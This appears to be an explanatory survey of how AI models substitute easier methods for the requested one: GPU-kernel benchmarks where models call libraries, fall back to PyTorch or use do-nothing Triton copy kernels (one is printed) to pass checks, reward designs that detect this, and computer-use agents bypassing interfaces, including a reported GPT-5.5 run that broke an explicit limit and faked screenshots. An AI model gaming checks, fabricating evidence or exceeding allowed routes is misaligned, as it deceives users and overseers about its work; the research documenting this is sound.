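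Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark, lists library calls among the common ways models avoid the task. Some models write a CUDA kernel and then never call it. The update introduced larger inputs, more varied random tests and a guideline for spotting impossible speeds. For example, multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. An H100 processor needs at least 0.138 milliseconds for this in the example's number format, so a faster result must have skipped some of the work. But a library call performs the whole computation, so it passes both this check and the stricter tests. The lab recommends that people inspect high-scoring code.

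### How a reward for correct output favours the library

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, describe a model that they trained by reinforcement learning to write CUDA. Its score for each attempt was

score = 0.3 + speedup if the output is correct, and 0 otherwise.

A copy of the reference runs at the same speed as the reference, so it would score about 1.3. A new GPU kernel that gives the right output at half that speed would score only 0.8, and one with a bug would score nothing. Without further checks, new code scores higher than the copy only if it is both correct and faster than PyTorch.

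In early experiments, small models such as a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 often copied the reference PyTorch program. Some put a faulty GPU kernel inside a Python `try` statement, so that the program fell back on PyTorch when the kernel failed. Others defined the final program as a subclass of the reference, so that it inherited the PyTorch code. The published prompt rules out most of `torch.nn`, PyTorch's collection of ready-made network parts, so at least some of these solutions break a stated requirement.

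The training method amplifies such behaviour when the model rarely succeeds in any other way. It scores each attempt relative to the others at the same task, as in the mathematics training described earlier. Suppose one of 16 attempts copies the reference and the other 15 are real but faulty GPU kernels. The copy gets an adjusted score of √15, or about 3.9, and each of the others gets about −0.26. Training strongly reinforces the copy and discourages every attempt to do what the user asked. If eight attempts had copied the reference and eight had failed, the adjusted scores would be only 1 and −1.

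Baronio and colleagues responded by giving no reward to code that used PyTorch's functional operators or contained `try`, `except` or `pass`. They also switched to a stronger starting model, QwQ-32B. The stronger model matters because a strict check only removes the reward for copying. If all 16 attempts score zero, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing.

With both changes, the trained model solved 82% of 100 new tasks and QwQ-32B solved 56%, each with 16 series of eight attempts. The trained model's average speedup rose from 0.53 to 1.10. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model to write GPU kernels if the reward excludes the easy alternative and the model already succeeds some of the time.

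### A GPU kernel that does no useful work

A simple safeguard is to require some Triton code in every solution. The program below would satisfy it:

```python
@triton.jit
def copy_values(src, dst, n, BLOCK: tl.constexpr):
    i = tl.program_id(0) * BLOCK + tl.arange(0, BLOCK)
    x = tl.load(src + i, mask=i < n)
    tl.store(dst + i, x, mask=i < n)

def multiply(a, b):
    c = torch.matmul(a, b)        # PyTorch does the multiplication
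    out = torch.empty_like(c)
    blocks = triton.cdiv(c.numel(), 1024)
    copy_values[(blocks,)](c, out, c.numel(), BLOCK=1024)
    return out
```

The program runs a Triton GPU kernel, marked by `@triton.jit`, but the kernel only copies a result that PyTorch has already computed. This extra step makes the program slightly slower than PyTorch alone.

Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TRITONRL*, designed a reward that excludes such code. They trained TritonRL, a model with 8 billion parameters, using two checks of validity. The syntax check returns 1 if the code contains a properly marked Triton GPU kernel. The functional check, func, returns 1 if Triton code does the required computation. For the part of the output that contains the program, the formulas are

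valid = syntax × func

reward = valid × correct.

To test correctness, Woo and colleagues run the program on five random inputs and compare the outputs with those of the reference. If the task is to multiply two matrices, a program that calls `torch.matmul` will match on all five. It would match on five thousand as well, because both programs use the same routine. Four possible solutions would score as follows:

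| Solution | syntax | func | correct | Reward for correct output | Reward with syntax check | Reward with both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to `torch.matmul` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The same call and a Triton copy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Multiplication in Triton | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Multiplication in Triton with a bug | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These formulas have the same structure as goal(o) × medium(o), and the validity term enforces the medium requirement. TritonRL also writes a plan before the code, and the reward for the plan uses speedup instead of correctness. That reward includes the same validity term, so a fast library call gets no plan reward either.

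### Detecting who does the work

The syntax check is a simple rule, but Woo and colleagues' functional check uses both a program, which looks for calls to PyTorch modules and confirms that the Triton code is in use, and an LLM judge, Qwen3-235B-Instruct. The judge's instructions require all the core computation to be in Triton. They forbid GPU kernels that only copy their input, add zero or multiply by one, and programs that skip a necessary step. They also require the kernel to address a known performance bottleneck and use the processor's parallelism well. Code can therefore fail the functional check even if it makes no library calls.

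Two other groups developed checks that depend less on a judge. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, trace references through the code, beginning at the main program, to see whether they lead to a custom GPU kernel. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DR. KERNEL*, record which Triton GPU kernels actually run. Each method has different blind spots:

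| Solution | Look for the Triton marker | Trace references in the code | Record what runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch code only | detects | detects | detects |
| Triton code that the program never refers to | misses | detects | detects |
| Triton code in a branch that never runs | misses | misses | detects |
| PyTorch result passed through a Triton copy | misses | misses | misses |

In Tehrani and colleagues' example of the third kind, a condition that is always true sends the program to PyTorch's attention routine, so the Triton version in the other branch never runs. In a case from Liu and colleagues, a model wrote a GPU kernel for layer normalisation, a common step in neural networks, but the program skipped it in PyTorch's default training mode.

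Detecting the last kind requires assessing what the GPU kernel does. Tehrani and colleagues use GPT-5 to judge this after the code has passed the tracing step. Liu and colleagues consider LLM judges too imprecise and instead measure the share of running time spent in the new GPU kernels. In the matrix example, that share would normally be small, because copying a large matrix takes much less time than computing it.

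### What fine-tuning did to two specialised models

Woo and colleagues also applied their checks to KernelLLM and AutoTriton, two earlier models that other teams had fine-tuned to write Triton. Both broke the functional requirement more often than the general models they were based on. For example, with ten attempts per task on Level 2, AutoTriton produced at least one valid program for only 11% of the tasks, compared with 49% for its base model, Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning.

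On Level 1, the same measure rose from 91% to 97%. Violations could still have become more frequent, because a task counts if just one of ten attempts produces a valid program. With a single attempt per task, AutoTriton produced a valid program for 65% of Level 1 tasks and 1% of Level 2 tasks.

An earlier version of the paper shows how much a syntax check alone would have concealed. These are the percentages of tasks that each model solved correctly in at least one of ten attempts:

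| Model | Level 1, syntax check | Level 1, both checks | Level 2, syntax check | Level 2, both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelLLM | 29 | 20 | 3 | 0 |
| AutoTriton | 70 | 50 | 76 | 0 |
| TritonRL | 58 | 56 | 42 | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64 | 53 | 60 | 12 |

With only the syntax check, AutoTriton appears to be the best model at both levels. With the functional check added, TritonRL scores slightly higher at both, and none of AutoTriton's Level 2 solutions still count as correct. Differences of a point or two mean little here, because some models that the table leaves out score slightly higher under the stricter check, which suggests that the figures come from separate runs.

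Reinforcement learning can't explain KernelLLM's violations, because its developers used only supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate examples. The examples came from KernelBook, which pairs PyTorch programs with compiler-generated Triton code. In one example that Woo and colleagues reprint, PyTorch performs a convolution, a compute-heavy operation common in image processing, and the Triton code only adds a constant to each channel of the result. A model that imitates such examples will learn to call the library, whatever the reward. Woo and colleagues therefore kept the KernelBook tasks but had other models write new solutions.

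AutoTriton used both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct output and a rule-based syntax check, so the drop from 49% to 11% can't be attributed to the reward alone. Woo and colleagues trained the same base model with their own data and reward, and it produced a valid program for 86% of Level 2 tasks. Because both the data and the reward differed, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward either.

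In the version of TritonRL trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, reinforcement learning raised the share of valid programs on the first attempt from 75% to 88% on Level 1 and from 22% to 28% on Level 2. A second version, trained on another model's solutions, also improved at both levels. Reinforcement learning with the validity term thus made violations less common, but these results don't show what would have happened without the term.

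Liu and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with and without their check that a Triton GPU kernel runs, and applied the check to both versions in the evaluation. The share of solutions that were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch stopped improving after about 50 steps in the version trained without the check, but kept rising in the other. In a later run with a larger model, Dr. Kernel-14B, the share of Level 2 solutions that failed the check fell from about 20% to 3%.

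### Results on frontier models

Models from frontier companies also do this, or did until recently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result on Level 2 fell from 60% to 12% under the functional check, although its developer had not trained it specifically to write Triton. Tehrani and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-5 with reinforcement learning and describe six ways models cheated during the project. In one, the program called PyTorch's routine for a recurrent network. In another, it called a PyTorch routine and then used Triton only to copy the output. The researchers also trained smaller models, so some examples may not come from GPT-5.

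With Tehrani and colleagues' checks in place, training raised GPT-5's share of correct first attempts from 43.7% to 77.0% on an extended version of KernelBench with 264 tasks. Its average speedup over PyTorch's compiler, which fuses operations automatically, rose only from 0.73 to 0.81. The researchers expected the smaller gain, partly because the reward gave limited weight to speed and partly because the trained model solved harder tasks, where speedups are lower.

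*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models in May 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Recent NVIDIA processors can multiply matrices much faster in a mode called TF32, with a small loss of precision. PyTorch users can turn it on with one line of code, but the benchmark had timed PyTorch without it. The paper found that a solution that only called the cuBLAS library with TF32 enabled could therefore appear much faster than PyTorch.

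The researchers turned on TF32 for the reference and added tests with larger, smaller and negative inputs. GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88. Turning on TF32 alone affected 21.2% of the problems, and the new tests alone affected 11.6%.

The tests with other inputs mostly exposed a different fault. In one case, GPT-5.5 had to apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. All the original test inputs were positive, so its program returned inputs of the expected shape unchanged, for an apparent 374-fold speedup. Unlike a library call, which gives correct results for all inputs, this program fails at the task because it gives wrong results for negative numbers.

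None of this shows how often current models substitute library calls for kernels. Zhang and colleagues had two LLM judges review all 453 solutions that still beat PyTorch after the changes, and confirmed four as cheating. But the judges looked for code tailored to the test inputs, not for library calls, and a solution that only calls PyTorch would rarely beat it. Measuring the rate would require applying a functional check like TritonRL's to all the correct solutions, including the slow ones.

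Lack of ability seems a weaker explanation for these models than for the small ones. GPT-5.5 gave correct results on 98.4% of the problems even with the new tests. In BF16, a lower-precision number format, its average speedup on Level 2 was 1.63, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to fusion. But beating PyTorch's matrix multiplication is much harder than fusing the simpler operations around it, so keeping the library call makes sense when the goal is speed.

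### How much library code may a custom solution keep?

A program that multiplies two matrices and then applies ReLU could use Triton for both steps, or use PyTorch for the multiplication and Triton for ReLU. In the second version, a new GPU kernel computes ReLU, but the library still does most of the computation. This is a partial substitution if the user wanted both steps in Triton, but an expert might write the same program if the user wanted a faster one.

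The evaluation prompt used by Woo and colleagues gives the model "complete freedom" to choose which operators to replace and lets it leave others unchanged. The judge, however, forbids leaving any part of the core computation to high-level PyTorch functions. AutoTriton's fall from 76% to 0% on Level 2 therefore probably includes solutions that followed the prompt but broke the judge's rule. TritonRL's training prompt was closer to that rule, since it told the model to replace as many operators as possible. The conflict is much smaller on Level 1, where each task has only one main operation, so a model that leaves it to PyTorch has nothing substantial left to replace.

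The more recent *daVinci-kernel* (2026) trains a model to write Triton using a library of optimisation techniques. Its prompt also lets the model leave some operators unchanged.

The choice of rule affects how often a model appears to cheat. Woo and colleagues rejected 35% of AutoTriton's single attempts on Level 1, while Liu and colleagues found cheating in about 10% of its code there. On Level 2, AutoTriton produced valid code for 1% of tasks under Woo and colleagues' rule, while 30.6% of its solutions were both correct and at least as fast as PyTorch under Liu and colleagues' rule. The groups also used different hardware and numbers of attempts, but much of the gap probably arises because Liu and colleagues accept partial solutions.

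They call a partial solution lazy optimisation if it replaces only a trivial step. In their example, the new GPU kernel performed a simple sum and took 0.014% of the total GPU time. Such a solution cannot be much faster than the original. If the replaced operations took a fraction f of the original time and the rest is unchanged, the speedup can't exceed

1 / (1 − f),

even if the new code takes no time at all. For f = 0.1, the limit is 1.11. A speedup of 1.2 requires replacing operations that took at least a sixth of the time, and only 9.2% of AutoTriton's Level 2 solutions reached it.

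Liu and colleagues treat this as a matter of degree. Besides rewarding correctness and speedup, they add the new GPU kernels' share of the total GPU time, so that a correct solution earns

reward = 1 + speedup + share.

They also discard most training examples with a low share. All those below 30% go, and those between 30% and 40% have a rising chance of staying. One objection is that a model could increase the share by making its own code slow. But the reward doesn't favour this. Let T be the running time of the reference, L the time that library routines take in the new program, and g the time that the new GPU kernels take. Then

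speedup + share = T / (L + g) + g / (L + g) = (T + g) / (L + g).

If L is smaller than T, this decreases as g grows, so slower code gets a lower reward, except above a speedup of 3, where Liu and colleagues cap the reward for speed.

A solution can still depend on a library call when new kernels take up most of its GPU time. In a better solution from one of Liu and colleagues' models, new kernels took 86.15% of the GPU time, but a convolution still ran in PyTorch. During training, the model had tried to write convolutions in Triton but could not match NVIDIA's highly optimised library, so it concentrated on fusing the other operations. The researchers see this behaviour as a sign of one of the root causes of lazy optimisation.

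Baronio and colleagues counted leaving the convolution in PyTorch as a form of cheating, and their stricter rule had some benefits. In one task, their model Kevin wrote a three-dimensional convolution and the operations after it as a single CUDA kernel. The first version had a speedup of 1.06, and the seventh reached 1.93. A rule that allowed library convolutions might have removed the incentive to write this kernel. But one example doesn't show that the strict rule produces faster programs in general.

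Zhang and colleagues allow library calls but make them less rewarding by timing PyTorch at its realistic speed. They acknowledge that this penalises models that recognise when cuBLAS is the best choice, but regard the effect as intended. This approach works for a benchmark that measures improvement over PyTorch. It would not help a developer who needs code without the library, for example to run on hardware the library doesn't support, because a correct library call would still pass.

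The right rule depends on why the user wants the GPU kernel. If the user wants a faster program, library calls are acceptable wherever they are the fastest option, and medium(o) is 1. If the user wants to replace the library, or to test whether a model can write a matrix multiplication, even one call to `torch.matmul` defeats the purpose. The request "Write a custom GPU kernel" fits any of these purposes, but a request could name the operations that must be in Triton and those that may stay in PyTorch. A grader could then check each operation.

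## Terminal scripts where the graphical interface was meant

A computer-use agent is a language model that operates a computer to do tasks for a user, such as editing a document or filling in a web form. It can work through the graphical interface (the windows, menus and buttons that people use) or run commands and scripts in a terminal. Both methods often produce the same file, but if the user needed the agent to go through the interface, running a script substitutes a different method, even though the file is correct.

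### Two routes to the same slides

An agent using the graphical interface receives a screenshot and chooses an action, such as clicking a point on the screen or pressing a key. The software around the model performs the action and returns a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the agent declares the task finished. An agent using the terminal writes a command or script, and the computer returns text.

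OSWorld, a widely used benchmark for such agents, includes the request "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." The presentation is already open in LibreOffice Impress, a free program similar to PowerPoint. An agent could do the task in either of these ways:

| Stage | Clicks and keystrokes | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| Find the slides | Look at the list of slides beside the main window | Search the disk for the open presentation |
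| Copy them | Click one slide, shift-click the other, copy and paste | Run a script that copies both slides inside the file |
| Save | Press Ctrl+S and confirm the file format | Have the script write the file |
| Check | Look at a new screenshot | Reopen the file and count the slides |

A presentation file is a compressed folder of smaller files that describe the slides, so a script can copy two of the descriptions without using Impress. But the script changes only the file on disk, and the open window still shows the old version. If the user then saves from that window, the new slides may disappear. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar accident. GPT-5.4 edited a document with a command, then looked at it in LibreOffice Writer, which still showed the old text. The agent concluded that its edit had failed, repeated the procedure and overwrote the correct file with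 an outdated one.

A script that clicks a button still uses the graphical interface, so it is not a command in this sense. OSWorld's agents, for example, move the mouse by writing Python. In WeaveBench, GPT-5.5 often took screenshots and moved the mouse through the terminal. When Li and colleagues classified these actions by what they did, the share of interface actions rose from 33.9% to 62.9%.

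### What an OSWorld score measures

In OSWorld, agents carry out 361 tasks on a virtual computer running Linux. A program checks the final state of the computer, and how the agent reached it doesn't affect the score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the tasks to see how many need the graphical interface. One reviewer classified every task and another checked a random sample.

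About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal. Some explicitly require one, such as force-quitting a frozen program from the command line. In another 30%, scripts can replace much of the intended interface use. One of these tasks is to fill the blank cells of a spreadsheet with the value in the cell above. The agent has to find out which spreadsheet is open, but a short Python script can do the rest.

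An OSWorld score therefore mixes scripting with interface skill. Suppose a model solves 60% of the tasks in which scripts can help and 60% of the others, for a score of 60%. If it improves only at scripting and now solves 80% of the first group, its score becomes

0.45 × 80% + 0.55 × 60% = 69%.

In this example, whose numbers are invented, the model gains nine points without getting better at using an interface. Real agents also get high scores by combining commands with interface actions. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gives a 79.5% success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the OSWorld benchmark, for an agent that issued 40.7% of its actions as commands.

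Removing a model's code tool does not always stop it from running commands. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4, which had no such tool, install two Python libraries for a task that involved collecting contact details in a spreadsheet. Epoch AI did not measure how often this happens.

A low score can be misleading too. *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 55 OSWorld tasks, changing only the format for specifying clicks and other actions. Qwen3.8 Flash Next scored 81.6 out of 100 with one format and 28.9 with the other, while Kimi K3 scored 32.7 with the first and 87.7 with the second. On one task, Qwen3.8 Flash Next wrote the horizontal position of a click as `[780]` instead of `780`. The software rejected all three attempts, and the task ended before the model had done anything on the screen.

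### Coding agents on interface tasks

In May 2026 *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) reported a direct test of how far commands can go. The experiment placed two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, inside the OSWorld-Verified environments and passed them the task requests, without adding any special method for controlling the interface. The results compare with those of the same models working as screen-based agents:

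| Model | Screen-based agent | Coding agent | Coding agent after an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (Codex) | 78.7% | 54.0% | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Claude Code) | 78.0% | 49.9% | 68.5% |

Even by the original scoring, the coding agents solved about half of a benchmark meant for graphical interfaces. The audit brought them much closer to the screen-based agents, within seven to ten points, but this gap is uncertain because the table has no audited scores for the screen-based agents.

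Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on OSWorld once with only a terminal and once with only the screen, mouse and keyboard. In both cases, GPT-5.5 also served as the judge, inspecting the computer to decide whether the agent had done what the user wanted by any route. The researchers reviewed the judge's reasoning. The terminal agent passed 79.1% of the tasks and averaged 14.3 steps per task, while the screen-based agent passed 77.3% and averaged 29.0.

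The judge credited some results that OSWorld's checks had missed because those checks tested for a particular state of the interface. The same problem may explain why the audit in the May experiment raised the scores so much. In any case, an agent that never saw the screen solved far more than the 45% of tasks that Epoch AI had identified. An OSWorld score is therefore weak evidence of interface skill unless the agent could use only the graphical interface.

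The terminal does less well when agents may not edit files directly. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave command-line and screen-based agents the same 440 tasks in 18 applications, but limited the command-line agents to a fixed set of commands for each application. The best command-line agent, running on GPT-5.5, passed 48.2% of the tasks, while the best screen-based agent, running on the older GPT-5.4, passed 59.1%. The command-line agent's rate rose to 69.3% after the researchers added missing commands. They used the benchmark's own checks to decide what to add, so they treat this figure as an upper bound. Much of the terminal's strength on OSWorld may come from bypassing the application.

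Some newer benchmarks make it harder to bypass the graphical interface. WeaveBench includes only tasks that need both the interface and commands, such as playing a desktop game to find a bug and then fixing its code. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 35.1% of these tasks with both available, 3.5% with commands alone and 1.8% with the interface alone. *Learn from Move* (2026) uses short tasks whose controls follow hidden rules, which the agent has to discover by trying the controls.

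### Why a script is often the better choice

Someone who asks for two more slides usually just wants the slides, whether the agent adds them through the graphical interface or with a script. In the terms used earlier, medium(o) is 1 either way, so the agent should choose whichever route works best.

Scripts are usually faster than the graphical interface. On 343 tasks that both kinds of agent could attempt, *OpenComputer* (2026) measured an average of 141 seconds for Claude Code, 288 for GPT-5.4 using the screen and 622 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 using the screen. However, the screen-based agents passed more of the tasks. Giving an agent both routes can avoid this tradeoff. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), a trained screen-based agent solved 41 more of 244 tasks when it was also given a command line.

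*Webwright*, by Lu, Xu and colleagues, extends the case for scripts to websites. Its agent writes programs that open a browser, find buttons and fields in the page's structure, and operate them. One program can fill in a whole form or wait for a slow page to load, whereas a screen-based agent would need a new decision for each click. On Odysseys, a benchmark of long browsing tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 60.1% with Webwright and 33.5% without it. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that other differences between the two setups may have contributed to the gain.

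The finished program is also reusable. Creating one cost an average of $2.37 with GPT-5.4, and a much smaller model could then complete related tasks by choosing among the saved programs. But websites change, so someone or something has to detect when a program stops working. Lu and colleagues expect agents to keep using clicks where a site is unfamiliar, unstable or inaccessible to code. The same limit applies to desktop software because, as *A Decade in a Day* (Wu, Tao and Guo, 2026) points out, most applications have no general set of commands.

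A model also has to learn when a command is worth using. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HybridCUA*, gave a terminal to Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and its OSWorld score fell from 38.8% to 18.4%. They then trained it on examples of both routes, followed by reinforcement learning with the reward

reward = accuracy + 0.1 × route.

The route term is 1 if the agent succeeds and its use of commands matches a label for the task, and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the label by running each task 16 times with the interface, 16 with commands and 16 with both, and comparing success rates and then step counts. A separate penalty discouraged commands that failed to run.

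The trained model, HybridCUA-9B, scored 53.6% and needed 14.0 steps per task, compared with 31.6 for the original. A version trained without the terminal reached 50.4%, so most of the improvement in accuracy came from training in general. The terminal mainly saved steps, reducing them from 22.1 to 14.0. HybridCUA-9B used commands for 85.8% of its steps when editing content, but mostly used the interface to adjust positions and layout, where it helps to see the result.

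This reward includes the medium only as a matter of efficiency. The label depends on which route worked best in the trial runs, so the route term would not teach the agent to take the slower route when a user needs it.

### When the route is part of the task

One way to tell whether using the graphical interface is part of the task is to ask whether the user would reject a script that left the computer in exactly the same state.

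Software testing is the clearest case. If a developer asks an agent to check that the "Duplicate slide" button works, a script that copies the slides will produce a correct presentation even if the button is broken. *GUITAR-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can explore an application and find its defects. On ordinary benchmarks, by contrast, agents learn to assume that the software is correct, so they treat an unexpected result as their own mistake and try again.

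A demonstration has to show the clicks, so a trainer who wants a recording for new staff gains nothing from one in which a file changes by itself. *Back to Basics* (2026) has a model write scripts that produce recordings of interface actions for training web agents. It prompts the model to "act like a careful human", to scroll to things before using them and to avoid unnecessary clicks. The model writes code, but running that code has to leave a usable record of actions in the interface.

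An audit may require evidence from the graphical interface without requiring every change to be made there. In one WeaveBench task, Claude Opus 4.7 had to bring 12 desktop settings into line with a policy and provide screenshots as proof. It changed most of the settings by command, because clicking through them all would have been slow, and used the settings editor for the screenshots. The run scored 0.92 out of 1. If the auditor had wanted to know whether an employee could make the changes in the editor, the same run would have substituted commands for the work being tested.

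Some applications log only the changes people make through the graphical interface. An expense system, for example, might record who pressed "Approve" and when, while a script that edits the database could set the same status but leave no log entry. The interface may also fill in details that users never see. Zhou and colleagues found that command agents sometimes created the right object but gave it the wrong name or identifier, when the graphical interface would have supplied the correct one automatically.

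The user may also limit what the agent can access. *HybridCUA* notes that a terminal lets an agent do more in a single action, so a cautious user might restrict it to one window. Researchers set similar limits to keep a measurement meaningful. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures the speed of computer-use agents, tells Codex to reach the test desktop only through the supplied interface. The required interface is not always graphical. Wu and colleagues compare how easily agents can program old and new versions of applications, so the agents must work through the application even where an outside library could produce the same file.

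Agents sometimes break such a limit knowingly. Another WeaveBench task required GPT-5.5 to reorder five sections of a document with Writer's Navigator panel and to provide screenshots taken during the move. The agent acknowledged in its reasoning that it was not allowed to use the command line directly. It then unpacked the document, reordered the sections with a script and made three dialog boxes to pass off as the Navigator panel. The document could have satisfied someone who wanted only the new order, but the screenshots were fake.

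It is unclear how common this is. Li and colleagues classified 1,735 failed runs by GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and put 35.2% of them in a group that includes bypassing the interface, faking screenshots and inventing measurements. Fabricated images accounted for half of that group, so the share of failed runs in which bypassing was the main fault was smaller. The tasks also had unusually demanding evidence requirements, which gave agents more opportunities to fake evidence.

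### When a model skips the tool it needs

Models can also make the opposite mistake and use no tool when the task requires one. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested this with 1,000 questions from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. For 750 of them, the model needed to look up a value with a mock tool. The tool returned a different value from the one a model would probably remember, so answers from memory could be identified. The other 250 needed no tool. The prompt told the models when to use a tool and when to answer directly.

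Soni separates four faults:

| Fault | What the model does | Rate for Grok 4.3 | Rate for Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping the tool | Answers without a valid call | 11.8% | 20.6% |
| Ignoring the result | Calls the tool but does not use what it returns | 1.7% | 30.4% |
| Fabricating output | Adds details that the tool did not return | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Unnecessary use | Calls a tool for a question that needs none | 0.8% | 98.4% |

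Grok 4.3 did best of the 19 models in the main comparison, using the tool correctly on 86.3% of the questions that needed it. Skipping the tool was the most common fault on those questions for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. Model size does not explain unnecessary tool use. Llama 3.1 70B called a tool for 77.7% of the questions that needed none, while the similarly sized Qwen2.5 72B never did.

In this benchmark, a model that skips the tool normally gets the value wrong. Outside the benchmark, a remembered share price or drug dose may happen to be current, so the answer is right. But the user asked for a value that had just been looked up, and can't tell from the number whether it was. Soni does not claim to know whether a wrong value came from memory or was made up.

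An answer can imply that a model used a tool when it did not. Two other models, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, made no valid tool calls on the questions that required them. In several answers they still wrote "Per", followed by the name of a tool and a plausible value. For mistral-7b, the software that reads the model's output may have failed to recognise some calls. A tool call is only text until that software recognises and runs it, so the record of executed calls is better evidence of tool use than the answer.

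## How instructions and specifications state the medium

How often a model delivers the wrong medium depends partly on how the user indicates the right one. A user can rely on shared convention, on context such as existing files, on an example of the output, on an explicit instruction, or on an interface that accepts nothing else. Someone who wants a Lean proof of the odd-number theorem could use any of these:

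| Way of stating the medium | What the user does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Convention | Asks for a "machine-checked proof", for which Lean is a common choice | The model picks another proof assistant |
| Context | Sends the request from a folder of Lean files | Other parts of the context point elsewhere |
| Example | Attaches a finished Lean proof of a similar theorem | The model copies the wrong features |
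| Explicit instruction | Writes "Prove it in Lean" | The model overlooks it among other instructions |
| Interface | Accepts only files that Lean compiles | The file compiles but contains no proof |

The table lists statements of the medium roughly from weakest to strongest. Experiments suggest that an instruction is stronger than an example, even though an example shows the finished result.

### What a request implies

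In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of how people mean more than they say. In one of his examples, a driver tells a passer-by that he has run out of petrol, and the passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by doesn't say that the garage is open or sells petrol, but the driver can infer both because the reply would be pointless otherwise. Grice called such an implied meaning an implicature. It depends on the assumption that speakers cooperate, which for Grice means that they give enough information but not too much, say what they believe to be true, stay relevant and speak clearly.

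Suppose a user pastes a file of Rust code and asks a model to add a function that sorts the records. The request doesn't name a language, but the model can infer that the user wants Rust, because a Python function would be of little use in a Rust file and a cooperative user who wanted Python would have said so.

Grice's account also offers a way to test whether a requirement is implied or stated, because speakers can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves. The user with the Rust file could add "Python is fine, this is only a sketch", but someone who had written "It must be in Rust" would contradict that instruction by adding the same thing.

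Grice called an implicature generalised if it arises in almost any setting, and particularised if it depends on the occasion. That someone who asks for a summary of a report wants a few paragraphs of prose is normally a generalised implicature. The inference from the pasted file to Rust is particularised. In the table, convention relies mostly on generalised implicatures and context on particularised ones.

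Grice described people who recognise each other's intentions. A language model may reach the same conclusion simply because such requests and replies occur together in its training text. Either way, an implied requirement has to outweigh the model's prior for its default medium, and it is usually weaker evidence than an explicit instruction.

An implicature also needs shared background, which is sometimes missing. In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, Dubray (2026) used Claude models to audit and repair his restaurant's payment software. An early version of the repair issued refunds automatically. Dubray ruled this out because the software could not restrict refunds to particular employees, so any staff member could have issued them. Refunds had to go through the payment company's dashboard instead. This tool requirement came from how the restaurant was organised,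 and the formal analysis of the code could not have revealed it.

### How often models meet unstated requirements

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured what happens when a prompt leaves out a requirement. They collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They took some from published prompts and used GPT-4o to generate others based on possible failures and the outputs of smaller models. They kept those that at least one of three annotators thought important.

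Each prompt included 10 of the 20 requirements for its task. The selection varied between prompts, so the researchers could compare how often a model met the same requirement when the prompt included it and when it didn't. Scripts and LLM judges checked the outputs, and the judges agreed with human labels 95.6% of the time on average.

Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average. But in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This share was 70.7% for format requirements and 22.9% for conditional ones, such as a weather warning that matters only for some trips.

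The figure for format probably overstates how well models infer a medium. The format requirements that Yang and colleagues mention include starting with a summary and avoiding special characters, which matter much less than the choice between a program and a proof. A model can also meet an unstated requirement without inferring anything. For example, a model that always writes Python will satisfy every user who wants Python but doesn't say so. Yang and colleagues suggest that post-training has built many common format requirements into the models.

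Defaults can change when a developer updates a model. The researchers compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 70B. When a prompt didn't state a requirement, an update lowered compliance with it by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write text that readers could skim, unless the prompt asked for it.

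Stating everything creates a different problem. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. Some requirements conflicted, but many that did not conflict also suffered. The effect on whole outputs can be severe because an acceptable output has to meet every requirement. If the 19 requirements were independent, the chance of meeting all of them would be

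0.987¹⁹ ≈ 0.78 at the higher rate, but

0.85¹⁹ ≈ 0.05 at the lower one.

Requirements in real prompts are not independent, so these numbers only illustrate the scale. But they show why a model can miss a medium requirement in a long prompt even if it would follow that requirement if it were the only one.

One solution is to state only the requirements the model would otherwise miss. Yang and colleagues wrote a program that searches for a good subset of requirements to include in a prompt. It raised average compliance by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by 41% to 45%, dropping format requirements especially often. The shorter prompt depends on the defaults of one model version, so the researchers recommend testing all requirements, including unstated ones, whenever the model changes. Stating the medium is still usually worth the extra sentence, because the wrong medium can make the whole output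 useless.

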